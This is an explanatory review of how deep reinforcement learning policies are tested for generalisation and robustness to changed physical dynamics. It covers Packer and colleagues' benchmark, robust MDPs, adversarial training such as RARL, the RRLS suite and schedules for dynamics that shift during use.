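Packer and colleagues meant R to represent the conditions in which a designer could realistically collect training data, and E the rare cases that a deployed system must still handle. They trained each algorithm separately on D, R and E, then tested each trained policy on all three. They label the nine resulting pairings with two letters, so RE means training on R and testing on E. Training lasted 15,000 episodes and each test lasted 1,000. They repeated the whole process five times, including each algorithm's hyperparameter search.

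"Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" scores policies by the percentage of successful episodes instead of the average return. In its Roboschool walking tasks, an episode is successful if the robot travels 20 metres, and this criterion stays the same when the robot's body changes. The reward does not, because a heavier torso makes a robot use more energy, which lowers its reward even if it walks just as well.

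Three figures condense the nine success rates:

Default = DD

Interpolation = RR

Extrapolation = (DR × DE × RE)^(1/3)

Extrapolation is the geometric mean of three success rates, so it is lower than their ordinary average when the rates are uneven. If the rates are 90, 30 and 80 per cent, the ordinary average is 67 per cent but the geometric mean is (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8)^(1/3) = 0.6, or 60 per cent. If the 30 fell to 0, the ordinary average would still be 57 per cent, but Extrapolation would be 0.

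### How the plain algorithms did

Packer and colleagues first tested A2C and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a related algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Averaged over the six tasks, PPO with a small memoryless network scored 78.2 on Default, 70.6 on Interpolation and 48.4 on Extrapolation. Policies trained on D usually performed worse in R and worse still in E. Training on R mostly removed the drop in R without any special method, because the agents learned to handle the variety they met in training.

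PPO's scores differ widely between tasks. On CartPole, it scored 100, 100 and 86.2, so a memoryless policy can balance poles across the whole R range without knowing their length. On Hopper, it scored 85.5, 39.7 and 10.4. On Pendulum, it failed to learn the ordinary version and scored 0 on Default and Extrapolation. Without Pendulum, PPO's averages rise to 93.9, 78.3 and 58.0, so some of its apparent weakness at generalising came from failing to learn one task.

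Videos of the simulated cheetah suggest how variety in training helps. Agents trained on R or E leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer steps than agents trained on D. They could recover after landing on their faces, but they ran more slowly. The success rate doesn't reflect their lower speed, because a slow robot that covers 20 metres counts the same as a fast one.

### EPOpt and RL²

Packer and colleagues also tested two methods designed for varied environments, each combined with both A2C and PPO.

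EPOpt (ensemble policy optimisation) trains mainly on the environments where the agent does badly. In each round, the agent plays 100 episodes, each with newly drawn parameters, and EPOpt updates the policy using only the 10 episodes with the lowest returns. If short poles cause most failures, most of those 10 episodes will have short poles. The aim is to maximise the average return over the worst tenth of cases. EPOpt finds these cases only among random draws, whereas adversarial methods search for parameters that make the agent fail.

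EPOpt wastes data. Packer and colleagues let it learn from every episode for the first 100 rounds (10,000 episodes) so that the agent could acquire basic skills. Over the remaining 50 rounds, it kept only 500 of 5,000 episodes.

RL² aims to train an agent that adapts to its current environment. The policy is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step, it receives the current state, its previous action, the reward that followed and a signal for whether the episode has ended. The environment's parameters stay the same for two consecutive episodes, and the memory carries over from the first to the second. In principle, the agent can use the first episode to learn how the pole responds and the second to balance it well, so Packer and colleagues scored only the second.

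The table shows the averages over all six tasks. The RL² agents used recurrent networks and the others used memoryless ones.

| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

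Packer and colleagues conclude that plain algorithms generalise better than specialised ones, but their table only partly supports this. EPOpt with PPO scores highest on both Default and Interpolation, and A2C leads only on Extrapolation.

Each of these leads also depends on a single task. A2C leads on Extrapolation because of Pendulum, where it scored 90.3 and EPOpt with PPO scored 54.7. Without Pendulum, EPOpt with PPO is slightly ahead, 60.2 to 58.4. EPOpt with PPO leads on Interpolation because A2C barely learned Hopper. Without Hopper, A2C leads 89.8 to 86.0. With five repetitions and such uneven tasks, the data do not show that either method is better in general.

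The other three combinations did badly mainly because they failed to learn. EPOpt with A2C succeeded in only 2.5 per cent of episodes on D, where nothing changes between training and testing, so its low Extrapolation score is weak evidence of how well it generalises. RL² did better when its memory covered only one episode, apparently because the difficulty of training longer memories outweighed their benefit. With A2C, its Interpolation score was 65.2 for one episode, 46.3 for two and 41.1 for five.

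The Extrapolation score also puts specialised methods at a disadvantage because two of its three components, DR and DE, come from policies trained only on D. With that training, EPOpt has no hard environments to select, and RL² has no differences between environments to learn from. A fairer test would rely on RE, since these methods are designed for training across varied environments.

The results still support the conclusion that training on varied parameters brought most of the benefit, and that the extra techniques helped further only on some tasks. That conclusion is now historical, because the algorithms and the best ways of tuning them have changed since 2018. The 2026 comparison of robust and standard methods by Chen and colleagues is a better guide to current algorithms.

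### Who decides what is extreme

Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on D would struggle in R and fail in E. This makes the benchmark informative, because a test that every policy passes cannot separate good algorithms from bad ones. But the drop from D to E is partly a result of this choice. The same policies would have looked robust with narrower ranges, so the drop is not evidence of how fragile they are in general.

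The ranges also differ between tasks. In CartPole, the heaviest pole has ten times the default mass, while Hopper's torso never exceeds 1.5 times its default density. Hopper was still much harder, so "extreme" refers more to where a setting lies relative to R than to how difficult it is.

In MountainCar, PPO scored higher on Extrapolation (90.2) than on Interpolation (84.1), even though Extrapolation tests unfamiliar conditions. Packer and colleagues explain that E contains many settings with a strong push, which gets the car up the hill quickly. The default force is 0.001, and E draws the force uniformly from 0.0001 to 0.0005 and from 0.005 to 0.01. Because the upper interval is 12.5 times as wide as the lower one, about 93 per cent of the cars in E have at least five times the default force. Drawing from the two intervals equally often, or reporting weak and strong pushes separately, would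 have avoided much of this problem.

Recent work often keeps the same design. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) includes a task in which mass and friction range from 0.5 to 1.5 in training, and from 0.1 to 0.5 and 1.5 to 2.0 in testing. For simulated walkers, gravity ranges from 4.9 to 14.7 m/s², or half to one and a half times Earth's gravity. These ranges are round multiples of the default values and are not based on how much friction or weight varies in real machines.

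### Training on random parameters, and what it costs

Training on R is a form of domain randomisation, a common way to prepare policies for real robots. The designer lists the uncertain physical quantities, such as the friction between a gripper and a box, and chooses a range for each. The simulator draws new values for every episode, and the agent learns one policy across all episodes. If the real friction lies within the chosen range, the real robot resembles the simulated ones in that respect.

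*Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that agents trained across many environments often do worse in individual ones than they could. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) measured this shortfall in *Contextualize Me* with CARL, a library of familiar tasks in which the experimenter can set the physical parameters and decide whether the agent sees them. Of CARL's 145 adjustable parameters, 99 per cent affect the dynamics.

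A general agent was trained on CartPole with 64 pole lengths between 0.25 and 0.75, without being given the length, and a separate specialist was trained for each length. The general agent's typical return was at least 30 points lower than the specialists', and it completed about 40 per cent fewer episodes.

But the plain agents of Packer and colleagues succeeded in every CartPole episode over the same range of pole lengths, while force and mass also varied. The loss that Benjamins and colleagues found is therefore not inherent in the task. Benjamins and colleagues used a different algorithm, C51, which learns the distribution of returns for each action, and better training might have closed the gap. The difference between general and specialised agents depends on how well the general agent learned as well as how much the environments conflict.

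Benjamins and colleagues also swept each parameter of Pendulum from 0.1 to 2.2 times its default, using an agent trained only on the default version. The agent handled different starting angles and speeds well, but did badly under many changes to gravity, pendulum length, maximum speed and the duration of a simulated step. Performance worsened gradually as the length approached either end of the range. The task was hard when the maximum speed was below 0.7 times the default, then suddenly became much easier above that. A test at only two or three values could easily have missed this threshold.

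### Policies that know the parameters, infer them, or do neither

The experimenter can give a policy the current parameters, for example by adding the pole's length to the four numbers it receives. Otherwise, the policy can infer them from experience or use one behaviour for the whole range of values.

Benjamins and colleagues prove that a policy cannot always be optimal if it is neither told which environment it is in nor able to infer this from experience. If the best action in some state differs between two environments, and the policy receives the same input in both, it must act suboptimally in at least one. Suppose, for example, that action A earns a reward of 10 in one environment and 1 in the other, that action B earns 1 in the first and 10 in the second, and that both environments are equally likely. Over ten choices, a policy that knows its environment earns 100. A policy that can't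 tell the environments apart earns 55 on average, whichever action it prefers. A policy that infers the environment from its first reward averages 5.5 on the first choice and earns 90 on the rest, or 95.5.

Knowing the parameters helps only if the best actions differ between environments, so the benefit depends on the task and the range of parameter values. The results of Benjamins and colleagues vary accordingly. On a simulated walker with varying viscosity, agents that received the viscosity learned faster, reached a higher return and failed less often in tests. The agent that received only this changing value did better in tests than one that received every parameter, including the constant ones. On Pendulum, with lengths from 1 to 2.2 times the default, knowing the length made no meaningful difference to average performance.

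In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the same Pendulum task from CARL and found a large difference when they compared a policy that received the true parameters, one that received nothing extra and several that inferred the parameters. In the last kind, a second network read 20 recent transitions and summarised them in a few numbers for the policy. The table shows average returns, where values closer to zero are better. The middle column shows the version whose second network was a transformer trained to improve the policy's own objective.

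| Parameter that varies | Policy knows it | Policy infers it | Policy does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | −280 | −318 | −355 |
| Length | −160 | −221 | −348 |
| Mass | −148 | −165 | −175 |
| All three | −384 | −382 | −575 |

The ranges probably explain why the two studies disagree about length. In one step of duration Δt, the pendulum's angular velocity changes by

[(3g / 2l) sin θ + 3u / (m l²)] Δt

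where u is the motor's torque and θ is the angle from upright. The motor's effect depends on 1/l². From 1 to 2.2 times the default length, it varies by a factor of about 5, which one behaviour can apparently handle. Iannotta and colleagues used lengths from 0.1 to 2 times the default, so the effect varied by a factor of 400. The same equation helps explain why mass mattered so little in their results. It affects only the motor term, and only by a factor of 20 over the same range.

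Early in an episode, the second network has few transitions from which to infer the parameters, so the policy has to act on a poor estimate. Iannotta and colleagues suggest that this is why networks that read 10 transitions often did slightly better than networks that read 30.

A policy with a bad estimate can do worse than one with no estimate. When only mass varied, a version that combined its information by simple averaging and learned to predict the true mass scored −374, while the policy with no estimate scored −175. This contradicts the abstract's claim that policies with such information did better in all settings.

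Iannotta and colleagues also tested the policies on a real robot arm that pushed boxes across a table. They trained the policies in simulation with random mass and friction, then tested them with four boxes of different weights on three surfaces. The policy with no estimate succeeded in 69 per cent of trials, and the three kinds of inferring policy in 71 to 78 per cent. When the boxes' centre of mass also varied, the best method, which trained its second network to predict the next state, succeeded in 48 per cent of trials. The other two succeeded in 33 and 31 per cent, about the same as the policy with no estimate, which succeeded in 32 per cent. Each method had only three training runs, and one run of the weakest method had failed even in simulation, so the ranking is uncertain.

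If the physical parameters are known, rescaling a trained policy's inputs and outputs can sometimes replace further training. Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard (2025) do this in *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem*. The pendulum equation implies that if the length and the motor's maximum torque both increase fourfold, the pendulum can make the same motions in twice the time. A policy for the short pendulum can therefore control the long one if a program doubles each angular velocity before the policy receives it and multiplies the resulting torque by four. Pascoa and colleagues found no loss of performance between systems that match in this way. The rescaled policy still did better than the original when the systems did not match, for instance because the motor stayed the same.

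Most of these parameters change the dynamics gradually, which favours policies that don't use the parameters' values. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* classes gravity and actuator strength as "overlapping" parameters, for which one robust policy often works across the range. It contrasts them with changes such as reversing an actuator, so that the same command pushes in the opposite direction. No single response to the current state works for both directions, so a policy has to know or infer which one applies. A benchmark that varies only masses and lengths may therefore underrate policies that infer the dynamics.

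Giving an agent information about the parameters does not reliably help it outside the training range. Benjamins and colleagues varied CartPole's pole length along with the interval between the agent's decisions. Agents that received the information handled more of the long intervals, but neither kind of agent extrapolated reliably. When pole length and gravity varied together, the agent without the information did much better. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the two effects cancel. According to the cart-pole equation, they can cancel only partly, because doubling both leaves the pole's angular acceleration from gravity unchanged but halves the effect of each push.

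Methods designed for extrapolation have had mixed results too. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) reports tests on a cart-and-pole task with values far outside a narrow training range. A plain baseline did better than both methods meant to generalise when gravity changed, but one of those methods did best when the pole's length changed. On a pendulum task, the methods performed similarly up to a mass of about 1.6, above which the baseline did best.

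## Testing against the worst case within a range

A policy can succeed at most settings in a range and still fail badly at one, such as a heavy torso on a slippery floor. An average over the range can hide that failure. Some researchers therefore judge a policy by its return at the worst setting, and some algorithms optimize that return directly.

### The objective

The model behind this approach is the robust Markov decision process, in which the designer knows only that the dynamics lie somewhere in a given set. The aim is to find the policy that achieves

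max_π min_{P ∈ U} J(π, P)

Here π is a policy, P is one possible version of the dynamics, and J(π, P) is the expected return of π when the environment follows P. The uncertainty set U contains every P that the designer wants to guard against. The inner minimum is over the dynamics in U, and gives the worst expected return for π. The outer maximum is over policies, and gives the policy whose worst expected return is highest.

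Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed the theory separately, and both papers appeared in journals in 2005. They address statistical error in transition probabilities estimated from records. A policy that is optimal for slightly wrong estimates may do badly under the true probabilities.

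### A short route beside lava

Suppose an agent can reach a goal by two routes. One takes four steps beside lava, and the other takes ten steps across safe floor. As in lava world, each step costs 1 point, the goal earns 50 and the lava costs 50 and ends the episode. On each step of the short route, the agent slips into the lava with probability p. The safe route always earns 50 − 10 = 40. The short route earns, on average,

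J(p) = 100(1 − p)⁴ − 50 − [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + (1 − p)³]

The first two terms combine a gain of 50 if the agent survives all four steps with a loss of 50 if it doesn't. The bracket is the expected number of steps.

| Slip chance per step | Short route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.0 | 40 |
| 1% | 42.1 | 40 |
| 2% | 38.4 | 40 |
| 5% | 27.7 | 40 |

The short route is better than the safe route only when the chance of slipping is below about 1.6 per cent. If the uncertainty set is [0, 1%], the short route earns at least 42.1, so it is the robust choice. If the set is [0, 5%], the short route may earn only 27.7, so the safe route is the robust choice. The designer's range therefore determines which route is chosen, even when the floor is the same. A designer who chooses the wider range gives up 6 points if the floor turns out not to be slippery.

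*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) reports the same pattern in trained agents. On a 4-by-6 grid modelled on a frozen lake, a method that allowed for unexpected slipping learned the longer, safe path, while a comparable method that did not allow for it learned the shortest path.

### Why the worst case is easier to find one state at a time

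In the lava example, one number describes all the uncertainty. In a larger problem, every state and action may have its own set of possible outcomes, and nobody can try all the combinations. Iyengar's solution adapts dynamic programming, which starts at the end of a task and works backwards:

V(s) = max_a min_{p ∈ U(s,a)} Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + V(s′)]

V(s) is the best worst-case return from state s, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. U(s,a) is the set of possible distributions over the next state after action a in state s. If the values of the next states are known, the calculation finds the worst distribution for each action and then selects the action with the highest result.

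This works only if the worst case in one cell doesn't limit the worst case in another. An uncertainty set with this property is called rectangular, because in a rectangle any horizontal position can go with any vertical position. If the set is not rectangular, the worst distribution for one cell may rule out the worst distribution for another, so the cells can't be solved one by one. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (2023) notes that the problem is NP-hard for general sets, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. A slightly looser kind of rectangularity requires the choice to be independent between states but not between actions. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that, in general, the backward calculation can handle only these two kinds.

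For rectangular sets, the extra computation is modest. Nilim and El Ghaoui describe it as practically nothing in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. But in Iyengar's tests on random problems, the robust calculation took nearly twice as long as the ordinary one with 500 states and almost five times as long with 2,000 states (650 seconds against 136), though the code was not optimised.

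### How rectangular sets exaggerate the danger

Rectangularity can add combinations of dynamics that could never occur together. Suppose the lava lies to the left of the short route for two steps and to the right for the next two. A steady wind now blows from an unknown side and pushes the agent off course with probability 2 per cent per step. This wind is dangerous on only two of the four steps, so the short route earns about 42.1 at worst and is still the better choice. A rectangular set lets the wind change direction halfway, which makes all four steps dangerous and lowers the worst case to 38.4. The agent then takes the long route, even though the real wind can't change direction.

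In a purer example from Iyengar, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are blue or green in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is 1/3, but a rectangular set allows the urn's contents to differ between the announcement and the reveal. If the proportion of blue is completely unknown, the calculated chance of red could then be anything from 1/9 to 1.

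Rectangular sets can also let the dynamics change each time the agent returns to the same state. This is more reasonable when the real dynamics have time to change between visits. Iyengar suggests that it may suit road traffic, where delays can change before a driver passes the same junction again, but not a data network, where a message may return almost at once.

Nilim and El Ghaoui find that a worst case that stays fixed throughout the task seems hard to compute, so they solve for one that can change at every step. The result is at least as pessimistic as it would be with a fixed worst case. When later rewards count steadily less, however, they prove that the gap between the two shrinks to zero as the task gets longer. Letting the worst case change over time may therefore matter less than letting it combine dynamics across states that cannot occur together, as in the wind example.

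### The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite

A simulated robot's mass is the same in every state, so a range of masses is not a rectangular set. Benchmarks for such robots therefore estimate the worst case by trying many settings. The *Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite* (*RRLS*; Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) standardised this procedure for six MuJoCo tasks. Each task has versions with one, two or three uncertain parameters, except the inverted pendulum, which has at most two. The table gives the largest set for each task, with default values in brackets.

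| Task | Uncertain parameters |
|---|---|
| Ant (four-legged robot) | Torso mass 0.1 to 3.0 (0.33); front left leg mass 0.01 to 3.0 (0.04); front right leg mass 0.01 to 3.0 (0.06) |
| HalfCheetah | Friction 0.1 to 4.0 (0.4); torso mass 0.1 to 7.0 (6.36); back thigh mass 0.1 to 3.0 (1.53) |
| Hopper | Friction 0.1 to 3.0 (1.0); torso mass 0.1 to 3.0 (3.53); thigh mass 0.1 to 4.0 (3.93) |
| HumanoidStandup (a humanoid gets up from the floor) | Torso mass 0.1 to 16.0 (8.32); right foot mass 0.1 to 5.0 (1.77); left thigh mass 0.1 to 8.0 (4.53) |
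| InvertedPendulum | Pole mass 1 to 31 (4.9); cart mass 1 to 11 (9.42) |
| Walker (two-legged robot) | Friction 0.1 to 4.0 (0.7); torso mass 0.1 to 5.0 (3.53); thigh mass 0.1 to 6.0 (3.93) |

These ranges are far wider than those of Packer and colleagues, and they are lopsided. The ant's front left leg can be 75 times as heavy as normal, while the cheetah's torso can be barely heavier than normal. The hopper's default torso mass lies outside its range, so the test never includes the hopper at its default mass.

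To estimate the worst case, RRLS takes evenly spaced values from each parameter's range and tests every combination. With 10 values per parameter, three parameters give 1,000 settings. Zouitine and colleagues ran each trained policy for five episodes per setting. The worst case is the setting with the lowest average return.

This estimate can make the policy look better than it is, because the true worst setting may lie between two points of the grid. It can also make the policy look worse than it is, because the lowest of many noisy averages is probably low partly by chance.

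### How the baselines did

Zouitine and colleagues tested five methods on the three-parameter versions. All of them build on TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control.

- TD3 itself trains only on the default robot.
- Domain randomisation draws its parameters from the uncertainty set.
- M2TD3 learns to predict returns for different parameter values and trains against the values that it predicts will be worst.
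- RARL trains against a second agent that disturbs the robot.
- NR-MDP also uses a second agent, but blends that agent's action with the robot's own.

Each method trained for 5 million steps with 10 random seeds. The table shows the average worst-case return on each task. The last column rescales the results so that TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1 on every task, then averages over the tasks.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid-Standup | Walker | Rescaled average |
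|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −124 | −546 | 69 | 64,577 | 114 | 0.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 20 | 2,211 | 245 | 64,887 | 1,318 | 0.52 |
| M2TD3 | 2,323 | 2,032 | 274 | 71,901 | 2,214 | 1.00 |
| RARL | 960 | −212 | 170 | 67,822 | 360 | 0.33 |
| NR-MDP | −745 | −819 | 6 | 48,318 | 16 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 did best overall, but many of the differences are uncertain. On HumanoidStandup, it leads plain TD3 by about 7,300 points, but its standard deviation between seeds is about 24,300. The evidence is much clearer on Ant, where M2TD3 scored 2,323 with a standard deviation of 649, while domain randomisation scored close to zero.

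RARL beat domain randomisation on Ant and HumanoidStandup but did worse on the other three tasks. The text of the RRLS paper mistakenly reverses these results. Even M2TD3, the best method, was not very robust in absolute terms. Its worst-case return on Hopper was less than a quarter of its average of 1,193 over the whole grid.

### A second agent that tries to make the first one fail

A grid becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. Ten values for each of six parameters give a million settings. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) replace the grid with a second agent, called the adversary. They start from the idea that a wrong parameter acts like an extra force. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, resembles a force on the feet against the direction of motion. A robot that can withstand well-aimed pushes from the adversary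 might therefore also cope with changes that nobody anticipated.

At every step, the adversary observes the same state as the robot and chooses a force, up to a fixed limit. It can push only at certain points, such as the hopper's foot or the centre of the pendulum. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's reward. The robot's policy trains for a while against an unchanging adversary, then the adversary trains against an unchanging robot policy, and the cycle repeats. If the adversary never changed, the robot could learn to resist only one pattern of pushes.

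In one attack, an adversary waited until the cart was moving fast and the pendulum was upright, then pushed in the direction of the cart's motion. The cart had to go even faster to keep the pendulum from falling. A push the other way would have been easier to handle, since the cart could have slowed down.

The limit on the force acts like the size of the uncertainty set. With a limit of zero, RARL is ordinary reinforcement learning. With a very high limit, the adversary can always win, and the robot learns nothing useful.

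Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with TRPO, the standard algorithm it builds on. They then changed the robots' mass and friction, which had been constant during training. The RARL policies earned significantly more reward than the TRPO policies for most combinations of mass and friction on Hopper and HalfCheetah. This supports the idea that training against forces can prepare a robot for different physical parameters. The later RRLS results support it more weakly. RARL's worst-case score was better than plain TD3's on all five tasks, but its improvement on HalfCheetah and Walker was only about an eighth of M2TD3's.

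### Using an adversary as a test

The same method can test a finished policy. The experimenter freezes the policy, trains a new adversary against it, and scores the policy by the return it earns against that adversary. Pinto and colleagues found that RARL policies did better than ordinary ones in this test. But the new adversaries applied the same kinds of force that the RARL policies had trained against, so the test favoured RARL.

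Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, ran a similar test on newer methods. On a walking task, their method, RACER, averaged 300 against fresh adversaries, while RARL averaged 258. This is weak evidence that RACER is better, because the test used only five seeds and the standard deviations were about 50. The test also doesn't show whether adversarial training helped at all, because Wu and colleagues report the ordinary algorithm's score only without an adversary.

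Each point on a grid fixes the robot's mass and friction for the whole episode. A learned adversary can respond to the robot's current state, pushing left at one step and right at the next, so it can do damage that no fixed change in mass or friction could cause. However, it tests the policy only against the attacks it has learned, whereas a grid covers its whole range evenly.

If the adversary is weak, the policy looks more robust than it is. For any adversary ν from the set N of allowed adversaries,

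J(π, ν) ≥ min_{ν′ ∈ N} J(π, ν′)

so the measured return can equal the true worst case or exceed it, apart from random noise, but it can't fall below it. In the lava example with the set [0, 5%], suppose an adversary controls the slip chance but has only learned to raise it to 1 per cent. The test would report a return of 42.1 for the short route, when the true worst case is 27.7. A low score against an adversary proves that a weakness exists. A high score may only mean that the adversary trained badly.

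Adversaries often train badly. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) points out that the balance sought in RARL, where neither agent can improve by changing only its own policy, can be prohibitively hard to find in deep reinforcement learning. Experimenters can reduce the problem by training several adversaries from different random seeds and reporting the lowest return, but this doesn't guarantee that they have found the worst attack.

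Even a strong adversary tests a policy only against the kind of disturbance the adversary controls, so a high score against it can overstate robustness to other changes. Zouitine and colleagues ran each NR-MDP policy against the adversary from its own training. On HalfCheetah, these policies earned 10,990 points, but the same method averaged 1,389 on the grid of masses and frictions and earned −819 in the worst case.

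### Does worst-case training sacrifice ordinary performance?

The usual objection to worst-case training is that real conditions are not chosen to make the agent fail. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic for this reason. In the lava example, the agent that prepares for a 5 per cent slip chance loses 6 points on an ordinary floor. In RRLS, RARL policies had a better worst case than plain TD3 but did worse on average over the grid.

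An adversary that is too strong can also spoil training. Wu and colleagues found that a simulated walker trained against such an adversary spent much of its time slumped and barely moving, so it had little chance to learn to walk well. Their method discourages attacks on a robot that is about to fall by reducing the adversary's reward when the robot is unstable. This raised returns on the walking task and made them more consistent. An older study of vehicle control, *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), found that variants of RARL performed poorly on both safety and efficiency, probably because the adversary became too strong.

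One reply is to base a smaller uncertainty set on data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) builds the set from recorded experience so that it contains the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence. If an agent takes 300 steps beside the lava without slipping, the designer can rule out a slip chance above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and the robust agent takes the short route. But the records describe only the floor as it was, so they offer no protection if the floor later becomes wetter.

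The set's shape matters too. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that giving each probability its own interval can produce very conservative policies. They recommend sets that contain the distributions reasonably consistent with the data as a whole.

Another reply is to replace the single worst case with an average over the worst fraction of cases, as EPOpt does with the worst tenth of its episodes. Suppose the slip chance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent. The short route then earns an average of 42.1 over the whole range, 40.2 over the worst half and 38.7 over the worst tenth, and it earns 38.4 in the worst case. A designer who cares about the worst half would therefore choose the short route, while one who cares about the worst tenth would choose the safe one. The designer can adjust the level of caution by changing the fraction, but must judge how likely each setting is, which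 the plain worst case does not require.

A third approach keeps ordinary return as the goal and treats worst-case return as a constraint. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes choosing each update to maximize ordinary return without lowering worst-case return.

Robust policies often seem to give up little reward when the estimated dynamics are correct. In Iyengar's early experiments, an agent had to decide when to stop a random process and collect a reward. The robust policies earned about 15 per cent less than the ordinary policies under the estimated probabilities, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. Iyengar explains that the two kinds of policy differed in only a few critical states.

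*Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) reports much lower worst-case costs with no substantial increase in ordinary costs, but its test problems had only two dimensions and two time steps. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a robust method on five MuJoCo tasks. The method matched or beat the others in the unmodified environments, and usually did so too when the physical parameters changed. The exception was an inverted pendulum on a very heavy cart, where most of the methods failed.

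The comparison by Chen and colleagues is much broader. Averaged over many kinds of disturbance, robust methods led standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the most severe. The lead shrank as conditions worsened, whereas one would expect it to grow if robust training mainly sacrificed ordinary performance for protection in extreme cases. But "robust" in that comparison includes methods that never search for a worst case. One of these, domain randomisation combined with the standard algorithm SAC, did best when the dynamics changed. It trains for average performance over its range.

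## Changes that happen while the agent is running

Most of the tests so far keep the dynamics fixed throughout each episode, but real machines also change during use. The change can be gradual, as when a joint rusts or a pump loses efficiency, or sudden, as when a technician replaces a worn part and restores the machine's performance. To imitate this, a benchmark needs a schedule that sets when the dynamics change and by how much, and a rule about whether the agent may keep learning in the meantime.

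### Jumps, drifts, cycles and random switches

*NS-Gym* schedules changes to an environment's parameters with two functions. A scheduler determines at each step whether a parameter changes, and an update function calculates its new value. In cart-pole, for example, the pole's mass could grow by 0.1 every step while gravity randomly increases or decreases every third step.

The same range of values can produce quite different tests, depending on the schedule of changes. *Tracking Drift* (2026) uses three schedules for the same MuJoCo robots. In the abrupt version, each jump multiplies the body's mass by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and the joint friction by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. In the linear version, the factors rise from the lower limit to the upper one, and in the periodic version they follow a sine wave between the same limits.

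*Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) gives every step a small probability of a change. One of its tasks averages eight changes over a million steps, but the number varies between runs. Two algorithms may therefore face different numbers of changes unless the experimenter uses the same schedules for both.

Changes can also happen only between episodes. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) weakens a robot's motors from one episode to the next:

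θ_n = θ_min + (θ_max − θ_min) exp(−a · max(0, n − n_start))

Here θ_n is the motor strength in episode n, n_start is the episode in which the wear begins, and a is the speed of the wear. If a is 0.01, the motors lose half of the strength they will eventually lose in the first 69 episodes of wear.

The difference matters most for agents with memory. If the motors change during an episode, the agent's earlier observations from that episode become misleading, whereas they remain valid if the motors change only between episodes. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents that adapt through memory alone, suggests using NS-Gym to test this by freezing the agent's network and comparing versions that remember everything, remember only recent steps, or receive a signal when the change occurs.

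### When movement counts as a shift

Whether a drift counts as a dynamics shift depends on what the state includes. Obstacles that move under a fixed rule do not count, because the state normally includes their positions. A pole whose mass grows by 0.1 per step also follows a fixed rule, but benchmarks treat the growth as a shift because cart-pole's state leaves out the mass. A change in the rule itself, such as when a mass that grew throughout training starts to shrink, is a shift whether or not the state includes the mass.

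### The Real-World RL suite

Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, introduced a suite of control tasks with built-in schedules. The experimenter chooses a parameter, its limits, the typical size of a change and the number of episodes between changes. The parameter can then

- stay constant,
- follow a random walk,
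- drift in one direction until it reaches a limit,
- drift to a limit and jump back to the other one,
- drift back and forth between the limits, or
- take a new random value from the range each time.

In the cart-pole task, the agent has to swing the pole up and balance it. The default pole length is 1.0, and the four levels of difficulty use these ranges:

| Level | Pole length | Standard deviation of a change |
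|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.7 to 1.7 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.5 to 2.3 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.3 to 3.0 | 0.20 |

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained two algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, under two of the schedules. One schedule gave the pole a new random length each episode. The other lengthened the pole by a random amount each episode and returned it to its shortest length after it reached the upper limit, like equipment that wears out and is then replaced. Wider ranges slowed learning in all four tasks in the suite.

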